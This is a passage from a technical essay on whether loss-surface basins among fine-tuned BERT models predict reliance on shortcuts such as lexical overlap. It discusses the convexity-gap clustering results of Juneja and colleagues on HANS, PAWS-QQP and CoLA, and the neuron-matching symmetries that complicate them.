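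McCoy and colleagues' explanation anticipates the argument about basins. They wrote that the loss surface probably has many equally attractive local minima, so the initial weights and the order of the examples determine more or less arbitrarily where a run ends. They did not measure the loss surface, but they published the weights of all 100 models, which Juneja and colleagues used to look for basins.

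### From three labels to a ranking

A model trained on MNLI chooses among three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), but HANS has only two, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen merged neutral and contradiction because it was often unclear which applied. For instance, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. To score a model, they took its highest-scoring label and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment.

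Juneja and colleagues needed a score for each of the two HANS labels, so that they could compute a loss as well as an accuracy. A classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each label, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Writing $z_E$, $z_N$ and $z_C$ for the logits of entailment, neutral and contradiction, they set

$$z_{\text{entailment}} = z_E,\qquad z_{\text{non-entailment}} = \max(z_N,\, z_C)$$

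HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so the output of a model trained on three labels must be converted. One method picks the most probable label, then merges neutral and contradiction into non-entailment. Another adds the probabilities of neutral and contradiction first, which sometimes gives a different answer. If a model gives entailment 40 per cent, neutral 35 per cent and contradiction 25 per cent, the first method returns entailment, but the second returns non-entailment, with 60 per cent. The methods can disagree only when no label has more than half the probability. McCoy and colleagues found that this almost never happened in the models they tested for the original HANS paper, so the choice made little difference.

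Merging MNLI's "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into "non-entailment" changes the accuracy expected from guessing. Choosing at random between the two HANS labels would be right half the time. A model that chose at random among the three MNLI labels would get 67 per cent of the non-entailing items right, because two of the three labels count as "non-entailment".

Juneja and colleagues then ranked the models by their accuracy on items where a given shortcut, usually lexical overlap, fails. They call models with low scores heuristic and models with high scores generalising. For some comparisons they took the five worst and the five best of the 100 models. The labels are relative to the other models in the group, because there is no fixed cutoff.

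The label "generalising" is relative. When Juneja and colleagues grouped the models into basins, the cluster that did better on these items averaged 30.1 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the other averaged 9.6 per cent. A typical "generalising" model therefore still gives the shortcut's answer on about 70 per cent of the items designed to expose it. The labels can obscure this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), which studied the same 100 models, describes the generalising ones as "relatively successful" and as using syntactic features. The scores support the first description, but the second is a claim about how the models work and needs more evidence than a ranking.

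### What a HANS score can show about a strategy

A single accuracy figure can rule out some strategies, but it can't identify the one a model uses. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order can't distinguish this subject-object swap from a repeated sentence. If it accepts a repeated sentence as entailment, it has to accept the swap as well. A copy of BERT that rejects 66 per cent of the swaps, and still answers "entailment" when one sentence does imply the other, must be using word order somehow.

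But a model can use word order without understanding grammar, as passive sentences show. "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors", and every one of the 100 copies got at least 99 per cent of such pairs right. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", and no copy got more than 4 per cent of those pairs right. All the models, including those at the top of the ranking, answered "entailment" to nearly every passive pair, whether or not the second sentence followed from the first. At best, they had learned to handle some constructions and not others.

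#### A bias towards "no"

A model could also get 100 per cent of the items where the shortcut fails by answering "non-entailment" to everything, without reading either sentence. It would then get every item wrong where the shortcut works, so the two accuracies have to be considered together. Juneja and colleagues found that, for all three shortcuts, those of the 100 models that did better on items where the shortcut fails tended to do worse on items where it works.

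The trade-off is too small to explain the whole ranking for lexical overlap. The copy that scored 55 per cent where the shortcut fails scored at least 93 per cent where it works, as every copy did, so its average over the two kinds of item is at least 74 per cent. By the same reasoning, the copy that scored 5 per cent averages at most 51.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent a model would get by always giving the same answer. So the best copy distinguishes the two kinds of item better, and isn't just more likely to answer no.

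The bias may matter more for conjunctions. "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" implies "The secretaries saw the actors", yet the lowest accuracy among the copies on such pairs was 72 per cent. The highest accuracy on the corresponding items where the shortcut fails was also 72 per cent. Some copies may have become more likely to reject an implication whenever a sentence contains "and". The published ranges don't show whether the same copies produced both figures.

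#### When a good score means less grammar

Juneja and colleagues found that models that resist the constituent shortcut tend to do worse on most of the other diagnostic items and on ordinary MNLI examples. They suggest that these models resist the shortcut only because they don't recognise grammatical units. If so, a high score on the constituent items is a sign that a model has learned less grammar.

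About 8 of the 13 percentage points in the 100 copies' average constituent score come from one template, in which a word such as "if" or "unless" introduces a clause. The copies averaged 41 per cent on this template. On two of the other four, no copy scored above 3 per cent. A model could get some of the "if" items right just by associating the word with non-entailment, without working out which clause it governs. One model in the original HANS study had no information about word order but still got 14 per cent of these items right.

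The subsequence shortcut shares features with the other two, and accuracy on its items rises with accuracy on both the lexical overlap and the constituent items. The label a model receives can therefore depend on which part of HANS is used. Most models that look good on lexical overlap are in the basin whose members tend to follow the constituent shortcut, so "generalising" here refers only to doing relatively well on lexical overlap items.

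#### Different strategies with the same score

Averaging over templates hides further differences. Suppose one model gets 75 per cent of items right on both the conjunction and the prepositional phrase templates, but none right on the other three lexical overlap templates. Another gets 30 per cent right on each of the five. Both score 30 per cent overall and rank equally, although the first has learned two constructions fairly well and the second is only weakly sensitive to all five.

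A model can even replace one shortcut with another and do very well on the items meant to detect the first. In the HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like HANS to the MNLI training data, and BERT then did very well on HANS. To check whether it had just memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out. In one run, the training data included passive pairs where the answer was non-entailment but none where it was entailment, and BERT got 0 per cent of the entailed passive pairs right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. If they had tested it only on the items where lexical overlap fails, it would have seemed to have mastered the passive.

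In other cases the extra training did carry over. BERT did well on some templates left out of that training, where the answer depends on an adverb such as "certainly" or "probably", and it improved on a separate set of sentences comparing two things, such as which of two animals is nastier. So retraining on HANS-like examples can teach a model something more general, but a high HANS score afterwards doesn't prove that it has.

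Some of this ambiguity comes from having only two possible answers. A model can correctly answer "non-entailment" because it follows the grammar, because it gives that answer for every passive sentence, or because it always gives that answer. A test can separate strategies better if each predicts a different output. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, did this with a question-formation task in which two rival rules each put a different word first.

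### Scrambled questions

PAWS-QQP, the diagnostic set for the paraphrase task, has a similar purpose to the lexical overlap part of HANS. Models are trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which contains about 400,000 pairs of questions, to decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) noted in *PAWS* that very few of these pairs have the same words but different meanings. Among roughly 1,000 pairs with identical words, only 20 per cent were not paraphrases, so a model loses little accuracy by accepting any pair with enough words in common.

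Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that swaps words or phrases of the same type within a question, and keeps the result if a language model rates it as natural enough. For example, it turns "Can a bad person become good?" into "Can a good person become bad?" People corrected or rejected the new questions, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least four raters agreed. The evaluation set has 677 pairs.

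BERT trained on QQP classified 90.5 per cent of ordinary QQP pairs correctly, but only 33.5 per cent of scrambled pairs. Adding about 12,000 scrambled pairs to its training data raised its accuracy on scrambled pairs to 85.0 per cent, with no loss on ordinary pairs. A model that used only words and pairs of neighbouring words gained only one percentage point from the same data. Evidently BERT could use word order, but the QQP training data rarely required it.

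The set is less good at ranking models that have been trained only on QQP. Unlike the HANS items used for ranking, the 677 pairs include real paraphrases, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Juneja and colleagues report their results on this set as an F1 score, which ignores correct rejections:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of paraphrases the model accepts, $FP$ the number of non-paraphrases it accepts, and $FN$ the number of paraphrases it rejects.

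*Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) reports both accuracy and F1 for the same evaluation set. A simple word-matching model had an accuracy of 28.21 per cent and an F1 of 44.01 per cent. A model would get exactly these scores by calling all 677 pairs paraphrases, if 191 of them are. BERT had a higher accuracy, 32.94 per cent, but a lower F1, 42.68 per cent. Its scores imply that it correctly accepted 169 paraphrases and correctly rejected 54 non-paraphrases, while the word-matching model correctly rejected none. BERT avoided the shortcut on those 54 pairs, but its F1 was lower because it also missed 22 real paraphrases.

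This matters for the basins that Juneja and colleagues found among their QQP models. The average F1 was 43.6 per cent in one cluster and 42.4 per cent in the other, both below the 44.0 per cent that a model would score by accepting every pair. The cluster with the higher F1 may resist the shortcut better, or it may come closer to accepting every pair. The averages don't show which is true, so one would need each cluster's accuracy on the non-paraphrases alone.

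### Unfamiliar kinds of grammar

In the third task, CoLA, a model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. For example, "Betsy buttered the toast" is acceptable, but "Betsy buttered at the toast" is not. In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) collected more than 10,000 sentences from linguistics textbooks and papers, usually with the original authors' judgments as labels. The training sentences come from 17 of these sources, as do one development set and one test set. A second pair of development and test sets comes from six other sources, which include work on passives, relative clauses and sentences with missing verbs.

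Warstadt and colleagues made this split to detect two kinds of overfitting. A model that has memorised particular sentences should do badly on new sentences from the familiar sources. A model that has learned only the grammatical points those sources discuss should do badly on sentences from the six new sources. Juneja and colleagues used the new sources as their diagnostic set. Unlike HANS and PAWS-QQP, this set does not target a particular shortcut, so a low score shows that what a model has learned transfers poorly, but not what the model does instead.

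The labels also limit what a score can show. When five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the sentences, their majority verdict disagreed with the CoLA label on 13 per cent. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points to errors in scanning the original texts, and the rest to missing context or differences in dialect. They measure agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for unrelated labels, regardless of how many sentences are acceptable. The students' majority verdict scored 0.713. In the basin study, the larger of the two CoLA clusters averaged 0.537 on the new sources, and the single model outside it scored 0.576.

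With test sets this small, some of the difference between two seeds will come from which examples happen to be in the set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this by fine-tuning the standard-sized BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, another paraphrase task. The 15 per cent of runs that did best on the validation examples were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the test examples, so most of their apparent advantage disappeared on new data from the same source. This kind of chance could explain much of the 1.2-point spread among the 100 BERT models on ordinary MNLI, and it is a reason for caution about small gaps on PAWS-QQP and CoLA. It can't plausibly explain a 50-point spread on thousands of HANS items, although those items come from only five templates and may not represent how the models handle word order in general.

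## The correlation found in fine-tuned BERT models

Researchers can use diagnostic sets to group models by their answers to unfamiliar inputs. Juneja and colleagues (2022; presented at ICLR 2023) asked whether the ordinary loss surface could be used to form the same groups. They divided fine-tuned copies of BERT into groups using only the loss on in-distribution examples, then compared the groups' scores on diagnostic sets.

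### The models and the measurements

The study covers three collections of models, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT:

| Task | Models | Passes through the training data | What differs between runs | Diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 100, published by McCoy and colleagues | 3 | Head's initial weights, data order | HANS |
| QQP | 100 | 3 | Head's initial weights, data order | PAWS-QQP |
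| CoLA | 48 | 6 | Data order only | Sentences from unfamiliar sources |

For CoLA, Juneja and colleagues used a Hugging Face training program because it produced larger barriers than the Google program they used for QQP. This was sensible for studying what barriers mean, but it makes the CoLA runs a poor guide to how often barriers occur.

They then drew a straight line between every pair of models for the same task, giving 4,950 lines for 100 models and 1,128 for 48. On each line they built nine mixtures, at steps of 0.1. They measured the loss of the mixtures and the two original models on the same random sample of 512 in-distribution examples from the validation set (examples held back from training). When they halved the sample for MNLI, no model changed clusters.

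An initial comparison used the five MNLI models that did best and the five that did worst on HANS items where the lexical-overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. Models within each group were well connected, but straight lines in weight space between the groups tended to cross a barrier in the ordinary MNLI loss.

They also plotted flat slices through the loss surface, each containing three models. Even three models of the same kind had a small bump in the loss between them. The bump was smallest for three generalising models and largest when the slice contained both kinds. The groups are therefore not perfect basins, because the loss in a perfect basin never rises above the tolerance between members, even in the middle of the triangle formed by three models.

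Behaviour also varied within the heuristic group. Loss on the HANS items was much lower midway between two heuristic models than at either model. So the region around these models contains parameter settings that do better on HANS, at least as measured by loss, than the trained models do.

However, accuracy did not consistently improve along with the loss. Loss depends on how confident a model is, so it can improve while accuracy stays the same. For example, if a mixture raises the probability of the right answer from 2 to 30 per cent, the loss on that item falls from 3.9 to 1.2, but with two possible answers the model still gets it wrong. Averaging heuristic models may mainly have reduced their confidence in wrong answers.

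### The convexity gap

To compare all the models, Juneja and colleagues needed a single number for each pair. The loss barrier is an obvious candidate, but it can miss a ridge when the two models lie higher than the ridge. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is

$$1.0,\quad 0.2,\quad 0.6,\quad 0.2,\quad 1.0$$

The baseline for the barrier is 1.0 everywhere because it is 1.0 at both ends of the line. The loss never rises above this baseline, so the barrier is 0. Yet each model has its own low point, where the loss is 0.2, and a ridge of 0.6 lies between the two low points.

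The convexity gap finds this ridge. It is the largest barrier on any sub-segment of the line. Writing $B$ for the loss barrier defined earlier, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{0\le\beta,\gamma\le1} B\big(\gamma\theta_A+(1-\gamma)\theta_B,\;\beta\theta_A+(1-\beta)\theta_B\big)$$

The numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fix the two ends of the sub-segment. In the example, the sub-segment from the second point to the fourth gives the largest gap. Its baseline is 0.2 and the loss in the middle is 0.6, so the convexity gap is 0.4. From the second point to the fifth, by comparison, the baseline at the middle point is about 0.47, and the loss is only 0.13 above it.

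The whole line is one of its own sub-segments, so the gap is never smaller than the barrier. The gap is zero only when the loss along the line is convex, meaning that the loss curve never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. The gap matches the definition of an $\epsilon$-convex basin, and Juneja and colleagues prove that no two models in such a basin can have a convexity gap larger than $\epsilon$. The converse does not hold for a group of three or more models, because the gap is measured only along the lines between pairs.

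This makes the convexity gap a stricter test than linear mode connectivity. The two models in the example are linearly mode connected, because there is no barrier on the line between their weights, but the convexity gap between them is fairly large. The gap suits the researchers' question of whether two models have straight, downhill routes to the same low points.

The strength of the correlation also depends on the measure used. When Juneja and colleagues sorted the MNLI models by ordinary barrier height, the correlation with HANS accuracy was about 0.50, compared with 0.67 for the convexity gap. The area under the loss curve also gave 0.67, but its clusters were less distinct.

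The gaps are moderate, with plotted values up to roughly 0.16 for MNLI and 0.35 for QQP. A 0.16 increase in loss lowers the typical probability on the correct label by about 15 per cent of its value, and a 0.35 increase lowers it by about 30 per cent.

### From pairs to clusters

Juneja and colleagues measured the gap for every pair of models. They then used these gaps to group the models with spectral clustering, a standard method for finding sets of items that are close to one another and far from everything else.

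The usual version of the method converts each distance into a similarity $s_{ij}$, which is high when items $i$ and $j$ are close together. It then gives each item a coordinate $x_i$ and chooses the coordinates to minimise

$$\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j)^2$$

under conditions that prevent all the items from landing on the same spot. Placing two similar items far apart adds a lot to the sum, so similar items end up near each other.

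In an example with four models, A and B have a similarity of 1, as do C and D, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. Two of the models must go at $+1$ and two at $-1$. If A and B go on one side, the method separates four pairs that each have a similarity of 0.1, and the sum is $4\times0.1\times2^2=1.6$. If A and C go on one side, it separates A from B and C from D, and the sum is $(1+1+0.1+0.1)\times2^2=8.8$. The method picks the arrangement with the lower sum, which keeps each similar pair together.

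Once every model has a position $w$ on this map, one can find the centre of each cluster, $c_1$ and $c_2$. Juneja and colleagues used the difference between a model's distances to the two centres as their predictor:

$$d(w)=\lVert w-c_1\rVert-\lVert w-c_2\rVert$$

The value is negative for models closer to $c_1$, positive for models closer to $c_2$, and zero for models equally far from both. It keeps information that a cluster label alone would lose, such as whether a model is near the boundary.

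A clustering method set to find two groups will find two in almost any data, so dividing the models into two clusters is not in itself evidence that two basins exist. The same procedure also divided a set of models based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, although their gaps showed no clear clusters. The table of gaps is better evidence. When the researchers ordered the MNLI models by HANS accuracy and coloured each pair by its gap, connected groups of models were visible.

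### Two clusters on MNLI

The 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster average 9.6 per cent on HANS items where relying on lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, compared with 30.1 per cent for the 88 models in the larger cluster. The best model in the smaller cluster scores about 16 per cent, around half the larger cluster's average.

The correlation between a model's position on the map and its HANS accuracy was 0.674, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation in accuracy (the square of the correlation). Sharpness, Juneja and colleagues' baseline, had a correlation of 0.242 and accounts for about 6 per cent.

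The cluster label alone accounts for less. Using the published means and the standard deviations (a measure of spread) of the two clusters, 0.110 and 0.033, the variation between clusters is

$$0.88\times0.12\times(0.301-0.096)^2\approx0.0044$$

and the variation within them is

$$0.88\times0.110^2+0.12\times0.033^2\approx0.0108$$

The cluster label accounts for $0.0044/(0.0044+0.0108)$, or about 29 per cent, of the variation in HANS accuracy. The rest is variation among models in the same cluster, nearly all of it in the larger one. There is therefore good reason to expect a low score from a model in the smaller cluster, but a model in the larger cluster could have any of a wide range of scores.

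Juneja and colleagues note that the relationship is gradual. Within the generalising cluster, models near the boundary behave slightly more like heuristic models than the others do. This helps a forecaster, who can use a model's exact position, but it does not fit neatly with the idea that each basin holds one distinct strategy.

#### What separates the two clusters

The researchers describe the larger cluster as syntax-aware and the smaller one as syntax-unaware, because the larger does better on lexical overlap items and the smaller tends to do better on constituent items. In the abstract, they say that one cluster behaves like a "bag of words" model, which uses the words in a sentence but ignores their order.

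This description can't be quite right for the smaller cluster. In every constituent item, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. A model that checked only word overlap would therefore accept them all and score zero on those where the shortcut fails. It would not do better than a model that recognises grammatical units.

Both results would be consistent with a model that relied on word overlap but also treated words such as "if" as signs of non-entailment. Such a model would still be syntax-unaware, but it would use more than the overlap shortcut. Neither the HANS scores nor the clusters directly show that the 12 models work this way.

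The clusters might instead differ in whether a model keeps track of word positions. Juneja and colleagues reject this explanation because cluster membership poorly predicts scores on the subsequence items. But a model that ignores positions would accept all these items, and so would a model that uses positions to look for unbroken runs. Both would score zero where the shortcut fails, so the link between clusters and subsequence scores could be weak even if word position were the real difference.

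### Clusters on QQP and CoLA

The QQP models also formed distinct clusters, and a model's position between them correlated with its F1 on PAWS-QQP at 0.642, nearly as high as the correlation on MNLI. However, a higher F1 on this set may only mean that a model comes closer to labelling every pair a paraphrase. The correlation therefore links the clusters to a difference in behaviour but does not establish what that difference is.

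On CoLA, almost all of the 48 models were well connected. One model accounted for every substantial convexity gap and formed its own cluster. It also had the highest score on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

A score this high is not very surprising. It is 2.6 standard deviations above the average of the other 47, and the highest of 48 draws from a bell curve is typically a little over 2 above the mean. It is more interesting that the disconnected model got the top score. If the two things were unrelated, that would happen by chance 1 time in 48, or 1 time in 24 if one also counts the case where the disconnected model scored lowest, which would have supported a link between basins and generalisation just as well. One can't say much about the CoLA basin until another set of runs produces more disconnected models. Juneja and colleagues think it is a matter of chance whether a given batch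 of runs contains any model outside the main cluster.

The CoLA result also shows that a developer could not predict from basins alone which models will generalise better. The smaller cluster did worse on the diagnostic set for MNLI and QQP, but the model outside the main cluster did better for CoLA. Being in the minority basin is therefore a sign that a model may behave differently, but not that it will generalise badly. To find out which basin is better, a developer would still need some out-of-distribution examples or other information about the models.

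#### Larger and smaller versions of BERT

The link may also depend on model size. In an appendix, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of BERT on MNLI and chose the best, worst and middling models of each size by HANS accuracy. Models of the smallest size, BERT-tiny, were entirely disconnected from one another. In BERT-small, the loss was low near each model but not between them. In BERT-large, there were no barriers, even between models with the highest and lowest HANS accuracy.

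The standard-sized BERT in the main experiments lies between these extremes. Basins can't sort the BERT-tiny models into groups if every model is separate from every other, and they can't separate the BERT-large models at all if no barriers remain, however much their HANS scores differ. The correlation may therefore require a network of intermediate size for its task. The plots do not rule out smaller gaps that still carry some information, but they give no reason to expect the clusters to persist as models grow.

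### What happened during fine-tuning

Heuristic models might only be slow learners that would join the generalising cluster with more training. To check this, Juneja and colleagues saved each QQP model after 15,000 steps, after 25,000 steps and at the end of training, at step 34,110, and tracked how its position on the map changed.

Some heuristic models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, while models near the centre of either cluster moved further in. The researchers conclude that the basins are separate local minima that can trap a training run, and that it may be possible to tell early in training which shortcut the finished model will follow.

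The movement further into a cluster is evidence against the slow-learner explanation. If all the heuristic models had been moving towards the other cluster, the central ones should have started to leave their own. But the test covers only the ordinary training schedule, and a model that has not switched by step 34,110 might still switch later. The weight updates also get smaller towards the end of training, which would keep models from moving far.

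The evidence for early detection is weaker, because step 15,000 is already 44 per cent of the way through a QQP run. The result shows that clusters are fairly stable over the second half of fine-tuning, but the random choices that select a basin probably have most of their effect much earlier.

The pattern also doesn't require a ridge that holds the models in place. If training keeps strengthening different features in two models, their weights will move apart and their convexity gap will grow, even if the barrier is only a by-product. The experiment therefore supports predicting a model's final behaviour from its position partway through training, but it doesn't show that the basin caused that behaviour.

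#### Predicting from the training loss

All the clusters so far depend on the loss on validation examples. Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI analysis using the loss on the training data and found a correlation of 0.695 with HANS accuracy, slightly higher than before. A developer could therefore find the clusters without held-out data.

Finding the basins requires many models. A convexity gap is measured between two models, so a single model can't be assigned to a basin without others to compare it with. Fine-tuning 100 QQP models took around 500 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), and comparing all the pairs took another 114. This is a modest amount of compute for a network of BERT's size, but the amount needed would rise steeply with larger models.

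### Whether the smaller clusters are just worse models

Overall quality remains a rival explanation for the correlation, and the published averages and standard deviations allow a fairly close check. The last column of this table divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of the larger cluster:

| Test | Larger cluster, mean (SD) | Smaller cluster, mean (SD) | Difference in SDs |
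|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 0.844 (0.002) | 0.839 (0.002) | 2.50 |
| HANS lexical overlap, accuracy | 0.301 (0.110) | 0.096 (0.033) | 1.86 |
| QQP, F1 | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) | 7.00 |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) | 2.40 |
| CoLA familiar sources, Matthews correlation | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one model) | 0.06 |
| CoLA unfamiliar sources, Matthews correlation | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) | −2.60 |

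On MNLI, the clusters' averages are 2.50 standard deviations apart on the ordinary test and 1.86 apart on HANS. By this measure, the clusters differ more in ordinary performance than in resistance to the lexical overlap shortcut. The researchers instead compare how much the clusters overlap, which is slightly less on HANS. If scores in the larger cluster followed a bell curve, about 9 of its 88 models would score below the smaller cluster's best model on HANS, compared with about 14 on the ordinary test.

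The two comparisons lead to different conclusions because the 12 models have very similar HANS scores. Their average is not as far from the larger cluster's in relative terms, but none of them scores close to it. Both comparisons are legitimate but not decisive. Ordinary MNLI accuracy is reported to only three decimal places, and the models differ so little that rounding matters. The published averages and deviations are compatible with a true difference of about 1.6 to 4 standard deviations, which includes the HANS figure.

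On QQP, the clusters differ by 7.0 standard deviations on the ordinary test and 2.4 on PAWS-QQP. The ordinary test separates them more clearly even under the least favourable rounding. A developer could probably tell which cluster a QQP model belongs to from its F1 on the ordinary test, without comparing any weights.

The CoLA figures favour the researchers' view. They write that the outlier is 0.6 standard deviations from the average on familiar sources, but their table gives 0.06. The table is right, because the averages differ by 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.017. The correction slightly strengthens their case because it means the outlier is ordinary on familiar sentences and unusual only on unfamiliar ones, but the outlier is still only one model.

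#### Correlations with ordinary scores

The exact positions on the map tell a similar story. They follow ordinary scores more closely than diagnostic scores on both of the tasks with larger clusters:

| Task | Correlation of position with ordinary score | Correlation of position with diagnostic score |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.737 | 0.674 |
| QQP | 0.859 | 0.642 |

With 100 models, chance could easily produce the difference between the two correlations on MNLI. A rough 95 per cent range for the correlation is 0.63 to 0.82 on the ordinary test and 0.55 to 0.77 on HANS. The QQP ranges, 0.80 to 0.90 and 0.51 to 0.74, do not overlap. Juneja and colleagues accept that ordinary performance is the better match on QQP.

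The MNLI figures nevertheless give some evidence that position is related to HANS accuracy beyond what ordinary quality explains. In the study's table of correlations, none of the HANS subsets has a correlation above 0.49 with MNLI accuracy. If quality were the only connection between position and HANS accuracy, the correlation between them should be about the product of their correlations with quality, which is at most $0.737\times0.49$, or 0.36. The observed value is 0.674. Validation accuracy is a noisy measure of quality, which makes the calculated value too low, so the gap doesn't rule out this explanation, but it does make it unlikely that the MNLI clusters merely rank models by overall accuracy.

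#### How far the replies go

The paper's main reply is that the smaller cluster is not worse at everything, as its scores on the constituent items show. But the paper attributes those scores to a failure to learn grammar, which makes it hard to separate awareness of syntax from overall quality.

A model that learned less during fine-tuning would do worse on ordinary examples and lexical overlap, and would avoid the constituent shortcut. The reply rules out a version of the quality explanation in which a poor model fails every test, but the 12 models could still be poorer because they learned less grammar. The difference hardly matters for prediction, but it affects whether "strategy" is the right word for what the clusters have in common.

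A direct test would compare models from the two clusters that have the same MNLI accuracy. If those from the smaller cluster still did worse on lexical overlap, accuracy could not be the reason. The published averages suggest this is possible because the clusters' MNLI scores overlap, but the smaller cluster has only 12 models, so there would be few good matches.

Juneja and colleagues caution that they used the same validation set to measure the convexity gaps and to score the models, because the official test sets are not public. A model's luck on the validation examples could therefore affect both its convexity gaps and its ordinary score, making the two look more closely related than they are. The HANS and PAWS-QQP scores come from separate data, so the comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the quality explanation.

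The bias may be small on MNLI, because each gap uses only 512 of the 9,815 validation examples, or about 5 per cent. Using the clusters based on training loss would remove it, since no validation example influenced them. If those clusters matched HANS accuracy more closely than they matched ordinary accuracy, the case for a difference in strategy would be much stronger, but the study compares them only with HANS.

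## Whether the barriers are real and basins the right measure

The convexity gap sorts fine-tuned BERT models into groups with different HANS scores, but basins may not explain the difference. A barrier can exist between two networks that compute the same function, because their weights are arranged differently. Simpler measurements, such as the distance between two models' weights or the sharpness of each model's minimum, might predict behaviour as well as barriers do.

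### Matching neurons

Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three ways to find a reordering that lines up one model's neurons with another's.

Activation matching runs both models on the training examples, records every neuron's output, and pairs the neurons whose outputs are most similar. Finding the best pairing within each layer is the same problem as assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, which computers can solve exactly and quickly.

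Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the reordering $\pi$ that brings the two lists of weights closest together:

$$\min_\pi\ \lVert\theta_A-\pi(\theta_B)\rVert^2$$

This problem is much harder because reordering one layer also rearranges the weights going into the next. Ainsworth and colleagues solve it approximately by improving the order of one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

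The third method searches directly for a reordering that lowers the loss of the averaged model. It gave the best results but needed far more computation.

None of these methods always succeeds. On ImageNet, matching removed 67 per cent of the barrier. On CIFAR-10, standard-width ResNet-20s still had a barrier after matching. It disappeared only in much wider versions, which *BUMP* reports as 16 to 32 times the standard width. The methods may have missed a suitable reordering of the narrower networks, or those networks may have other symmetries. With so many possible orderings, a failed search doesn't prove that none would work.

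Juneja and colleagues applied these methods to their BERT models. Each attention layer in BERT contains 12 heads, which determine how much each word draws on every other word. When Juneja and colleagues matched the neurons within each head, the methods returned the original order. They concluded that the basins are probably separate even after reordering, though they noted they might have missed a permutation.

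The result is unsurprising for models that start from the same pretrained weights, and it is good evidence that shuffled neurons within heads do not cause the barriers. But the check was narrow because it left out swaps of whole heads and of neurons in the layers between the attention layers. Two of the three methods match similar neurons rather than minimize the barrier, and Juneja and colleagues do not say which method they used.

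### The wider symmetries of attention

Attention has many symmetries besides reordering. A head multiplies each word's vector $x$ by one table of weights, $W_Q$, to get a query, and by another, $W_K$, to get a key. The score that determines how much word $m$ draws on word $n$ is

$$s_{mn}=(x_mW_Q)(x_nW_K)^\top=x_m\,W_QW_K^\top\,x_n^\top$$

The score depends only on the product $W_QW_K^\top$. For any invertible matrix $U$, one can replace $W_Q$ with $W_QU^\top$ and $W_K$ with $W_KU^{-1}$ without changing that product:

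$$W_QU^\top\,(W_KU^{-1})^\top=W_Q\,U^\top(U^{-1})^\top\,W_K^\top=W_QW_K^\top$$

Reordering the neurons in a head is the special case where $U$ is a permutation matrix. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same freedom exists between the head's other two tables, which produce its output. Together with swapping whole heads, these changes account for every symmetry of a basic attention layer, except at a negligible set of weight settings.

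A head in BERT has 64 neurons, which can be ordered in about $10^{89}$ ways. But $U$ can be any invertible $64\times64$ matrix, and its 4,096 entries can all vary continuously, so checking only the orderings leaves out nearly all of the symmetries.

Such a check can go wrong even for a head with a single neuron. Suppose the query weight is 1 and the key weight is 4 in one model, and they are 4 and 1 in another. Both products are 4, so the two heads compute the same scores. With only one neuron, a matching method has nothing to reorder, and the heads count as already aligned. But the averaged weights are 2.5 and 2.5, and their product is 6.25, so the averaged head computes different scores.

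The amount of freedom depends on how a model represents word order. BERT adds position information to the input before the attention layers, which leaves all these symmetries in place. Many recent language models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The rotation comes between $W_Q$ and $W_K^\top$, so $U$ cancels only if it commutes with every rotation. In a head the size of BERT's, this reduces the free numbers for queries and keys from 4,096 to 64. Incomplete matching is therefore a bigger concern for BERT than for a similar model with rotary encodings.

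*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* used a broader set of symmetries, including invertible maps, to find lines with low or zero barriers between independently trained transformers. These were image classifiers and GPT-2 language models. Tran and colleagues object that its matching method does not account for the symmetry between queries and keys. A barrier that remains after reordering may therefore disappear under a more complete alignment.

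#### What this means for the BERT clusters

Symmetry can't fully explain the clusters. Two copies of the same function get the same HANS score, so BERT models with different scores must compute different functions. If the barriers came only from poor alignment, there would be no obvious reason for them to vary with HANS accuracy. The wider symmetries therefore do little to weaken the claim that barriers predict behaviour.

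The wider symmetries are a bigger problem for the claim that barriers steer training. Suppose a better alignment moved a copy of a generalising model into the heuristic models' basin. The copy would still generalise, so a run in that basin could have reached a generalising solution without crossing a barrier, and the barrier could not explain why it did not. Lubana and colleagues also infer from a barrier that two models work differently. The wider symmetries limit this inference too, because matching neurons within heads does not account for all of them.

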